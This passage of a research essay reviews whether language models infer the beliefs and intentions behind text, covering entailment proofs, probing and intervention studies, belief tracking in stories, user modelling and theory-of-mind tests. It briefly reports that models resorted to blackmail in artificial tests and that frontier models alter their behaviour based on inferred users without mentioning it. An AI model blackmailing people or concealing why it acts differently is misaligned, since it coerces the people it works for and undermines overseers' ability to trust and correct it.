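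The concession may therefore apply to more than code. If input-output examples in a text can teach a predictor what code does, ordinary writing may contain comparable examples. Recipes describe how the finished dish should look, and novels report what a character said, why she said it and how the listener reacted.

### Reference and the rest of meaning

The octopus most obviously lacks reference, the connection between the word "coconut" and actual coconuts. The philosopher Gottlob Frege distinguished reference from sense, the way an expression presents the thing it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that whether language models understand depends on which theory of meaning one adopts. If meaning includes sense as well as reference, a model's representations can arguably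 carry part of a word's meaning. On this view, the octopus may know a great deal about how "coconut" relates to "palm", "husk" and "milk", and lack only the connection to actual coconuts.

Even that link may be partly recoverable. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses such a reply to the octopus thought experiment. If the relations among a model's representations mirror the relations among things in the world, this shared structure might connect the representations to those things.

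Researchers can test this with the photo example. A network trained on text represents each sentence as a point in space, with sentences about dogs close to those about puppies and far from those about aeroplanes. A network trained on pictures arranges pictures in a similar way. If the two arrangements have nearly the same shape, a researcher can rotate one onto the other and match sentences to pictures without having seen a matching pair.

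*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) was the first feasibility study of this idea. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), a similar method sorted small pictures into ten categories with 47.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. *From Pairwise to Collective* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combined seven image-network configurations and three text networks before looking for the rotation. Matching each image network to each text network separately failed in 68 of 105 attempts, but the combined method never failed. On average, it ranked only about 1% of captions above a picture's true caption.

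The combined method still does poorly on harder tasks, with an average accuracy of 19.6% over ten collections of labelled pictures. The text also consisted of captions written for the same kind of picture, which suit the task much better than ordinary writing does. Still, these experiments count against the claim that form contains no information about what words refer to, because the method needs pictures but not examples of which words go with them.

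Bender and Koller anticipated a result of this type for translation. They wrote that if systems trained separately on two languages learned to translate as accurately as systems trained on matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. This position is consistent, but it makes their thesis harder to test, because any success could then be taken to show that the task didn't require meaning.

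They also meant more than reference by "meaning." In their example, Kim looks at a photo and says "What a cute dog!" Even if a system picks out the right animal, that doesn't establish whether Kim is sincere, being polite to the owner, or hinting that she would like a dog.

### What cooperative speakers give away

Text contains evidence of speakers' aims. People mostly try to say things that are true and worth saying. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which the listener already knows. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used this tendency to prove that whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is, can be worked out from a perfect predictor's probabilities.

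Their simplest proof assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that equal numbers of people have no cats, one cat and two cats. The only sentences they can say are "I have no cats", "I have a cat" and "I have two cats". At each step, a speaker picks one of the true sentences or stops, with equal probability.

| First sentence | Chance that the speaker repeats it | Chance that the other cat-owner's sentence comes next |
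|---|---|---|
| "I have two cats" | 33% | 33% ("I have a cat") |
| "I have a cat" | 43% | 13% ("I have two cats") |

The numbers in the first row are equal because anyone with two cats also has a cat. Those in the second row differ because someone who says "I have a cat" may have only one. In general, x entails y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. A perfect predictor gives these probabilities, so anyone could work out the entailments from them without having seen a cat.

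Real people don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues also considered speakers who follow principles of cooperative conversation set out by the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers weigh how much they tell the listener against the effort it takes. The probability that a speaker with beliefs w produces text z is

p(z | w) ∝ exp(α × I(z; w) − c(z)).

Here I(z; w) is how much z tells the listener about w, c(z) is the cost of producing z, such as its length, and α is the weight that the speaker gives to being informative. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Under these assumptions, x entails y exactly when

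p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares repeating y with stopping after y. They are equal when adding y after x would be as pointless as saying y twice.

The proof makes several demands:

- The predictor's probabilities must be exactly right.
- The listener absorbs everything the first time, so repetition never helps.
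- The cost of a text is the sum of the costs of its parts.
- Every possible state of belief has some chance of occurring among the writers.

The first demand is hard to meet. Merrill and colleagues estimated that someone testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting would need about 10 billion sentences, which is roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, the figure is about ten million times larger. A neural network can generalise from fewer examples, but the formula depends on how often people say the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that training does little to improve a network's estimate of it.

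Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on language models, including the largest Llama 2. It distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, and was generally more reliable with models that predicted text better. But on general collections of sentences, entailed sentences were more likely to come next, whereas the theory predicted that they would be less likely.

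This is probably because people repeat themselves more than the theory assumes, for example when they explain something. In six bodies of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. The researchers estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000. The networks had therefore learned something about entailment, but anyone who tried to extract it using the wrong theory of why people speak would have got the answers reversed.

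These proofs assume speakers' aims and use them to recover something else. Working out both together is harder, and for preferences, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what someone wants from how well they pursue it.

The 2022 paper also contains a more general theorem that doesn't require cooperative speakers. Text probabilities determine any relation of meaning, provided that any two candidate meanings would give some text different probabilities. The proof gives no method for extracting the relation. If the theorem is applied by analogy to motives, its condition would fail for a liar who writes exactly what an honest person would have written.

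### What a single utterance leaves open

Cheng and Cotterell's result is a newer and more precise version of the worry behind the octopus. They take M to be the meaning that a speaker intends, U the utterance, and C the context, which covers everything else, including who is speaking and what came before. A listener's uncertainty about M after hearing U has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

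H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the context is known, and the second is the uncertainty that knowing the context removes. Cheng and Cotterell prove that the total limits how often any system can recover the intended meaning from U alone, however much text it has learned from.

One study tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, as in "Have chewing gum?", and they did so in 20% of the lines. The highest achievable accuracy at identifying the intended pronoun was estimated at about 93%. A simple rule, which takes the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. Classifiers that used the internal activity of six models, with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, did little better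 than this rule. Three of the models had been trained on images as well as text.

The same ceiling would apply to a native Mandarin speaker who saw only a single line of subtitles. The theorem is about ambiguity and doesn't show that learning from text is worse than learning among people. Earlier lines of dialogue also count as context, and a language model can usually read thousands of words of it. Cheng and Cotterell leave open how far added context would raise the ceiling, though it cannot help with facts that don't affect anything people write.

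### Recovering hidden concepts

A hidden variable is identifiable if enough data would pin it down, up to harmless differences such as scale. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, asked whether predicting the next token can identify the hidden concepts behind a text. In their model, c is a combination of concepts, x is the text so far and y is the next token:

p(x, y) = Σ p(c) × p(x | c) × p(y | c),

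where the sum runs over all possible combinations of concepts. The concepts can depend on one another in any way. The text so far can affect the next token only through c, though, so c has to include everything in x that matters for prediction, even whether the sentence still needs a verb.

A language model makes its prediction by converting x into a list of numbers, f(x), and comparing it with a stored list for each possible token. Liu and colleagues set the resulting probabilities equal to the true ones and derived

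f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x)] + b.

The square brackets contain the logarithm of the posterior probability of every possible combination of concepts, given the text. A is a fixed table of weights and b is a fixed list of constants, so each number in the network's representation is roughly a weighted sum of these logarithms plus a constant. This is what recovering the posteriors "up to a linear transformation" means.

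For example, suppose the only concept is whether a reviewer is sincere or paid. After one "excellent", the posteriors are 0.64 and 0.36, and their logarithms are −0.45 and −1.02. If the result held here, every number in f(x) would be a mixture of these two logarithms. A researcher with labelled examples of sincere and paid reviews could look for weights that undo the mixing.

The approximation depends on these assumptions:

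- The model predicts perfectly, which requires enough data, a large enough network and successful training.
- The stored lists for different tokens vary in enough independent directions. Liu and colleagues expect almost any trained network to satisfy this.
- The text almost completely determines the concepts. They measure the shortfall by ε, which is 1 minus the probability of the likeliest combination, and the approximation becomes accurate as ε approaches zero.
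- Replacing one next token with another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

The third assumption matters most for hidden motives. Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent may shape a sentence without being visible in it. Their model can include such concepts, but their guarantee doesn't cover them. In the example above, ε is 0.36, far from zero. Jiang's theorem, which also treats text as the product of a hidden intention, has the same weakness.

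Liu and colleagues' evidence fits the theory where they could check it. In simulations, classifiers recovered the hidden concepts more accurately when the network could observe more variables. For real models, nobody has a full list of the true concepts, so they used 27 counterfactual pairs, each differing in a single two-valued concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, the difference between the representations in a pair aligned with a classifier for that concept, and much less with classifiers for other concepts.

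A is hard to undo in practice because it mixes a separate quantity for every combination of concepts. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have more than a billion combinations, while f(x) typically contains a few thousand numbers. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) show that when the text nearly determines the concepts, f(x) is also roughly a mixture of the log posteriors of the individual concepts. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have only sixty of these, two for each concept. They then try to undo this mixing without labelled examples, so that a researcher could read off the probability the network assigns to each concept.

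However, many ways of undoing the mixing fit the same representation. To choose one, they also assume that only a few concepts are active in any one text, and train a second network to find concepts that satisfy this assumption. They report advantages over sparse autoencoders, the standard tool for extracting concepts, including in tests on 113 datasets. But the data alone would not have determined a unique answer, and even a unique answer would not include names for the concepts.

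### Is a "concept" a mental cause?

In these theorems, a concept is only a factor that organises text. *Concept Component Analysis* defines it as a hidden variable whose values correspond to attributes people can interpret, and gives tense, plurality, sentiment, syntactic role and topic as examples. Of these, only sentiment is close to a mental state. A belief or an intention could be one of the concepts, but the mathematics would treat it the same way as a printer's template.

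The assumptions favour the factors that are visible on the surface. A glowing review almost completely determines that its tone is positive, so the result can cover tone. It doesn't determine whether the reviewer was delighted or paid. For that, a network needs more text from the same person. In the restaurant town, the chance that a reviewer takes money rises as she calls one restaurant after another "excellent":

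| Different restaurants reviewed, all "excellent" | Chance that the reviewer is paid | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.36 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.06 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Ten reviews nearly determine which type of reviewer wrote them. A network could then represent that type almost perfectly and still have no way to connect it to money.

To learn that, it would need other text that connects indiscriminate praise with payment, such as a newspaper's investigation or a reviewer's confession. Human writing contains a great deal of such text, because people constantly discuss why others said what they said. A network could use it to connect the hidden type with everything else people write about bribes, including how bribed reviewers behave when the money stops. It would have no such evidence about a motive that nobody has written about and that leaves no trace in the words. Most motives lie between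 these extremes, so experiments are needed to find out how much a given model has learned about them.

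## Do language models already infer the minds behind text?

One objection to modelling beliefs and intentions explicitly is that it's unnecessary, because a network that learns to predict text will learn to model them anyway. Researchers can test whether actual networks do this. Andreas divides the claim into two parts. The first is that a language model, while predicting text, sometimes forms partial representations of what the author, or someone mentioned in the text, believes and wants. The second is that these representations influence what the model writes next, much as a person's beliefs and desires influence what they write.

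To test the first part, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the mental state from the network's internal activity. To test the second, the researcher changes that activity and checks whether the output changes as the theory predicts. Both results should also hold in situations unlike those used to find them. Otherwise the network may be relying on a cue that happens to accompany the mental state in one collection of texts.

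### The early evidence

The best-known early case is the "sentiment neuron", which Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017. This single unit in a neural network tracked whether Amazon reviews were positive. By holding it at its highest or lowest value, they could control whether the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.

In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas studied two language models, BART and T5, on text adventures and simple laboratory protocols. Using probes, they recovered the state of the objects in the text with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that followed from the text without appearing in it. They then edited the representation of a full beaker to match that of an empty one, and the model never produced an instruction to pour from the beaker.

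The beaker experiment, which Andreas presents as evidence about beliefs, can't distinguish a representation of what the narrator believes from a representation of the beakers, because the narrator of a laboratory protocol is normally right about which beakers are full. Telling the two apart requires a text in which somebody is wrong or doesn't know something.

### How much a probe score shows

A probe can also score well for an uninteresting reason, which is that the words already give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from simple features of the input alone. For language models these features are mostly counts of short strings of letters or words. The useful quantity is the share of the remaining gap that the probe closes:

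(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and Garg sets it to 1 for published studies of language models. If the floor is 0.95, a probe that scores 0.96 has closed only a fifth of the gap between floor and ceiling.

Garg reanalysed several well-known results this way:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy from simple features | Accuracy from the network's activity |
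|---|---|---|
| Othello squares, as black, white or empty | 80% | 74% |
| Othello squares, as mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 99% |
| Whether a statement about a Spanish translation is true, after training only on comparisons of numbers | 49% | 97% |
| A user's age, gender, education or social class | 92–98% | 94–98% |

The Othello rows use the simplest kind of probe, and their floor is the score you would get from knowing who placed each disc but not which discs later flipped. The network represents the board by whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than by whether it is black or white. The result for truth also holds up, because a probe that had learned only the wording of number comparisons would not work on Spanish.

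The last row comes closest to the minds behind text, but it is the weakest evidence. It comes from a 2024 study of Meta's Llama-2-Chat that used conversations in which another model played different kinds of users. The conversations were written to reveal the user attribute being tested, so a classifier that only counts words could detect it almost as well as any probe. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user. Settling the question requires an experiment that changes the representation.

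### Who knows what in a story

The most detailed experiments of this kind concern characters in stories. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote short stories and asked a model what one of the characters believes a container holds. In one story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. If neither can see the other, Carla knows that her own container holds coffee but doesn't know what Bob's holds. The prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character doesn't know what a container holds.

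They proposed that the network solves the task in these steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of the character and container that go with that drink.
3. When the question arrives, it copies the labels of the character and container in the question, and uses them to find the matching drink's label.
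4. It uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

They call each retrieval a "lookback", because the network goes back to something it stored earlier in the text.

To test step 4, they ran the model on a second story, in which Carla and her container come first and her drink is tea. They then copied the network's activity at the last token of this story into the same place in the first story. The model should now say "tea" if this activity held the answer itself, or "beer", which is wrong for both stories, if it held only the label "first drink".

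Llama-3-70B gave both answers, depending on which layer the activity was copied from. (A network processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before.) Copying activity from beyond layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases, while copying from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". It is hard to see how a network that only matched familiar phrases would give an answer that fits neither story, but the proposed mechanism predicts that answer.

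In other stories, a sentence says whether Bob can see what Carla does. When the researchers replaced the network's activity for "cannot see" with its activity for "can see", the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. They found similar results in a smaller model and in the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and report that the mechanism also appears when a model reads an existing set of more varied stories.

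This is good evidence that these models can represent a character's knowledge separately from the facts. But it covers an easy case, since the stories state who saw what, the prompt explains how to treat ignorance, and the researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly. Much of the mechanism is also general-purpose and would work equally well for tracking who owns which coat. Bob and Carla are also characters, whereas a model usually has to infer an author's beliefs from what she chose to write, without being told what she has seen.

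### What models infer about their users

An AI assistant often has to guess things about the real person writing to it. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied these guesses in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of about 58,000 conversations and prompts, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. The questions covered 13 attributes, including gender, education, how much the user trusts AI, and whether the user is seeking the truth.

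They then took two copies of the same model. One copy read the conversation. The other received a question about the user, and its only information about the user was 128 numbers computed from the first copy's internal activity. The researchers trained the steps that produce these numbers and insert them into the second copy, until the second copy answered as the model would after reading the conversation.

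To change a guess, they calculated the average difference between, for example, users the model takes for men and users it takes for women, and added that difference to the model's activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size and 21% for a change computed from the full internal activity, without the 128-number summary. The edit could also affect ordinary writing, such as the choice of a story's protagonist or a film recommendation. Changing the intent the model attributed to a user affected whether it refused the same request.

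The edits were not very precise, since an edit aimed at one attribute also changed, on average, 37% of the answers about the other twelve. Some of these extra changes may be reasonable, because a different guess about education could justify a different guess about income. The method worked less well in Qwen3-8B, where random changes altered 27% of answers and targeted ones altered only about twice as many.

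Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes work on kinds of text they weren't trained on. Earlier researchers had often trained probes on prompts in which the user states an attribute or gives an obvious cue. For Llama, a probe trained this way scored 0.99 out of 1 on new prompts of the same type, but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Registering a stated attribute, such as "I am a retired nurse", is apparently not quite the same process as inferring it from how somebody writes.

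These results are stronger than the ones Garg criticised because they include successful edits. But they show only that the model's own guess exists inside the network and affects its output, not how often the guess is right. For larger systems, Holmov and colleagues cite Zhong and colleagues, who found that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who they infer the user to be, and rarely mention it.

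### Tests of theory of mind

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to others and to predict their behaviour from those states. In the classic test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child passes the test by saying that Sally will look for the marble in the basket.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), the philosopher Justin Tiehen reviews how language models have done on such tests. Michal Kosinski reported that by June 2023 GPT-4 matched six-year-old children. Winnie Street and colleagues tested GPT-4 and adults on chains of the form "I know that you believe that I want…". With six levels, GPT-4 answered 93% of questions correctly and adults answered 82%. Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the standard stories greatly reduced GPT-3.5's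 scores, which suggests that this earlier model had memorised the originals. Several later researchers tried to account for this problem.

*OmniToM* (2026) tests newer models on seven kinds of task. On one measure, GPT-5 scored between 73 and 91 out of 100, depending on the task, and the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B scored between 55 and 75. On the part labelled "mental source", GPT-5 scored 74 to 90 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81 to 93. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best systems can probably do better than this.

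Ullman's other criticism is that even a perfect score on a false-belief test won't show that a model has a theory of mind if the model solves the test differently from children. The test is informative about children because psychologists have some idea of how children solve it. The lookback experiments help here because they examine how a model reaches its answers, at least for simple stories.

### Can a text predictor have a causal theory of mind?

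Tiehen thinks that language models must be using another route. He starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that no system can learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. For example, church records from Murcia, Spain, show that between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. The records fit the theory that prayer brings rain, but they also fit the theory of the economists who studied them, that drought leads people to pray and also tends to end in rain. To choose between the two, a learner needs some causal assumption that didn't come from the records.

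Tiehen adds that theory of mind is a causal theory. It consists of claims such as "belief and desire combine to cause action", which nobody can understand without understanding causation. So if language models learn only associations, they have no theory of mind. He infers that they also can't assert, promise or threaten, because those acts require an intention to affect what somebody else believes. He explains their test scores by distinguishing mental states from the words for them. Although pain itself is hidden, a model can learn from text which words tend to accompany the word "pain".

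Pearl is right that associations leave causes undetermined, but the argument works only if text contains nothing more than associations. A model given only the dates of prayers and rainfall could not identify the cause, but the economists' paper would also give it their conclusion and their reasons. Text is full of reports of what happened when somebody intervened, including what a person did after being lied to, and people learn much of what they know about causes from such reports. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's view of deep learning is controversial but mostly takes it for granted.

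The distinction between states and words also fits the lookback experiments poorly, because their stories hardly mention mental states. The model has to infer what Carla doesn't know from the sentence "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions", and editing the network's activity for that sentence changes its answer about what she knows. This is still a small part of a theory of mind, since the experiments don't test whether the model can predict how Carla would act on her belief.

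Tiehen also argues that a system that understood minds would use that understanding all the time, by pleading, lying and threatening to get what it wants. He sees little sign of this and says that regular lying or threats of blackmail would be far better evidence than test scores. Models have since resorted to blackmail in tests, as in Anthropic's study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those situations were artificial, so they don't settle the matter. The absence of manipulation would prove little anyway, because a system could represent other people's minds very well and want nothing from them.

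### Good prediction without the underlying model

A physics experiment poses a more serious problem for the objection. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the kind of network used in language models on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

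The network's predictions were poor. The task should have been easy if it had learned Newton's laws, because force follows directly from the masses and the distance. The researchers searched for the formula that best described the predictions and found a different one for each sample of solar systems. In one sample's formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A network given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

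They ran a related test on Othello. They assigned 0 or 1 at random to each board position, trained a network on a few examples, and checked what it predicted for others. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that represents the board should make the same prediction for both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the network that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, and the same type of network without that training scored 0.71. In four other types of network, learning to predict moves helped, though the scores stayed below 0.7.

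These results are consistent with the earlier Othello experiments, because the board can be present in a network's activity even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning something new. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but allowed exactly the same legal next moves as the real board. The networks had kept as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

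Something similar could happen with motives. If a paid reviewer and a delighted one would continue a review in the same way, training a network to predict text does not reward it for distinguishing them.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure with planets can be avoided. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They also varied how much of the past the network could use. Given a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Johannes Kepler did, but given only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as in Newton's theory.

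The same type of network can learn either description, and modest design choices determine which one it learns. This is encouraging for anyone who wants networks to learn causes, but it is evidence against the idea that accurate prediction guarantees that they will. The equivalent design choice for text isn't obvious. Restricting a network to the last few words would presumably make it worse at inferring motives, since the evidence about a writer is spread over everything she has written.

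All of these networks were small and trained for a single purpose. A large language model learns from far more varied data, which should rule out many shortcuts. So although the experiments show that near-perfect prediction in one domain is weak evidence of an underlying model, large language models may still have one.

### Choosing goals as people do

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, a player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe. Nobody told the players which potions to attempt or that a test would follow.

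People tended to explore, learn several recipes and then rehearse them in turn. They guessed correctly on 40% of turns while learning and 64% in the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during learning but worse in the test, because they kept returning to recipes they had already solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to human choices, but its runs varied much less than people do. Even Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to imitate human participants, matched them poorly.

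This result alone is weak evidence about whether models can infer a writer's goals, since a psychologist can understand gamblers without gambling like them. In a more relevant version of the experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as the human participants, who were university students. A model with a good account of how students choose goals could have used it here, but the instruction made little difference. The models may have lacked such an account, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Asking them to predict a particular student's next choice would be a more direct test.

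### Do models have beliefs of their own?

A system with no beliefs of its own could represent everything a model represents about Carla or a user. Andreas argues that because language models learn from people who disagree, there is no reason to expect a model as a whole to believe anything.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that models may have some beliefs and intentions themselves. On the opposing view, a language model is like a library or a photocopier, and its words have meaning only because they derive from words that people wrote. They think this view can explain most of what models produce, including new sentences, but has trouble explaining new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Reign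 of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction.

Lederman and Mahowald think the name clearly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the reference can't come from the training text. They also find it strained to attribute the reference to the people who trained the model, built it, wrote the prompt or read the answer. They suggest the simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. According to a view called interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour.

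The evidence is a few examples, and they concede that the explanation from readers needs more discussion than they give it. Another possible explanation is that the model represents an imaginary author who has Robespierre in mind, and writes what that author would write. The intention would then belong to that author, not to the model. We can't distinguish between these explanations using one clever answer, but we might be able to by checking for consistency across many situations.

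This is roughly what Smolin and his co-author Bryan Wilder tested in 2026. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. Writing z for the single degree of belief that they inferred from the answers, they assumed that for a yes-or-no decision

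logit P(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and α and β are constants fitted for each question. With β positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely.

In the most capable models, where this number predicts new answers well, the probability a model gave when asked directly captured over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. The researchers also posed the same decision in different ways. Acting when the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often required a higher probability for the bet than for the stated threshold, while the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, treated the two versions almost alike.

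Interpretationists look for this kind of coherence, and it makes the idea of an imaginary author less necessary, since the answers agree without any prompt that describes one. But a model's beliefs are not entirely fixed. When the researchers had two models reason about a case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning came first. The test also measures only whether answers agree with each other, so a model could be perfectly consistent about who the werewolf is and still be wrong every time.

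### How far the objection succeeds

Current language models infer something about the minds behind text, and these inferences affect what they write. The view that they contain only surface statistics is no longer tenable. Most of the evidence about models' internal workings comes from models that researchers can inspect, which are weaker than frontier models. Larger models generally do better on behavioural tests, so frontier models probably infer more than those researchers have studied closely.

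That is not yet a reason to give up explicit modelling. The successful experiments involve things that the text states or strongly suggests, such as who saw whom or what sort of person is asking. None of them shows that a model can recover a motive the writer has tried to hide, and the planetary experiments show that a network can predict well while missing the cause. Recovering hidden motives matters a great deal for judging whether testimony is honest, though it may hardly matter for everyday conversation.

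Inspecting a network's implicit model of a writer is also difficult in practice, because somebody must first decide which beliefs and intentions to look for, just as they would when building an explicit model. To find out what a model had inferred about its users, Holmov and colleagues had to name 13 attributes, list their possible values and ask about each one.

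## How can thoughts and intentions be inferred explicitly?

An explicit model represents the beliefs, goals or intentions a person might have and infers them from what the person said or did. Cognitive scientists have built such models for single remarks and simple tasks. AI researchers have recently tried a looser approach on a much larger scale. They have a language model write out the thoughts that might lie behind a text, then train a model on those thoughts.

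### What the speaker could have said

If a teacher says "Some students passed the exam", most listeners conclude that not all of them did, even though the sentence would also be true if everyone had passed. As *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) explains, a speaker can cancel this inference, for example by adding "in fact, they all did". The inference is strong if somebody has just asked whether everyone passed, but weak if they asked whether anyone did.

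The rational speech act framework, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, explains such inferences as reasoning about a speaker's choice of words. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its basic version in three layers:

1. A literal listener knows only what sentences mean. On hearing an utterance u, she rules out every situation s in which u is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. Her resulting belief is L₀(s | u).
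2. A speaker who knows the situation chooses words that would inform this listener: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)]).
3. A pragmatic listener works back from the words to the situation that would have led the speaker to choose them: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s).

C(u) is the cost of saying u, and α, the speaker's rationality, measures how strongly she prefers more useful words. The cooperative speakers in Merrill and colleagues' proof about entailment have the same form.

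Suppose the teacher can say only "some" or "all", both words take equal effort to say, and α is 1. Suppose also that "some but not all passed" and "all passed" are equally likely beforehand. If everyone passed, a literal listener would assign the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 0.5 after hearing "some", so the teacher is twice as likely to say "all" as "some". If only some passed, "all" would be false, so she always says "some".

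| | Some but not all passed | All passed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the teacher says "some" | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The 0.75 is 1 / (1 + 1/3). The inference gets stronger as the speaker becomes more rational, reaching 0.94 at α = 4. It also depends on the listener's prior beliefs. If the exam was so easy that there was a 90% chance that everyone passed, "some" raises the probability that somebody failed from 0.10 to 0.25, so a listener who has understood the hint still thinks that everyone probably passed.

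The listener can use the same calculation to infer what the speaker believes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the teacher hasn't finished marking, knows only that some students passed, and so can't honestly say "all". After hearing "some", the listener's probability that somebody failed is 60% instead of 75%, and her probability that the teacher knows all the results falls from 50% to 40%.

These models have predicted people's judgments well in several areas, including implicatures and how people pick out objects. Their weakness for the present purpose is that they assume speakers are cooperative, and therefore honest. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes cooperation as the framework's most limiting idealisation, and its model adds a variable for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive. In the exam example, the basic listener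 is certain that everyone passed when she hears "all". If 20% of teachers say "all" whatever happened, her probability that everyone passed should drop to 0.79, and the probability that she is listening to one of those teachers rises to 0.43. This is easy to calculate, but whoever builds the model has to think of including dishonest speakers and estimate how common they are.

### From actions to goals

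Inverse planning applies the same reasoning to what people do. The observer considers each goal the person might have, works out how someone with that goal would plan, and compares the plan with the observed actions:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Σ P(plan | goal) × P(actions | plan),

where the sum runs over possible plans.

The hard part is modelling plans that go wrong. Many earlier methods assumed that people know the best route to their goal and depart from it only through random slips. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows how this assumption fails in a maze game where a player needs keys to reach one of three gems. One player uses a key on the first door to the red gem, then gets stuck at the second door because she hasn't collected the other keys. Human observers see at once that she wants the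 red gem. The random-slip model gives more probability to the yellow gem, because it is now the only one she can reach without a key.

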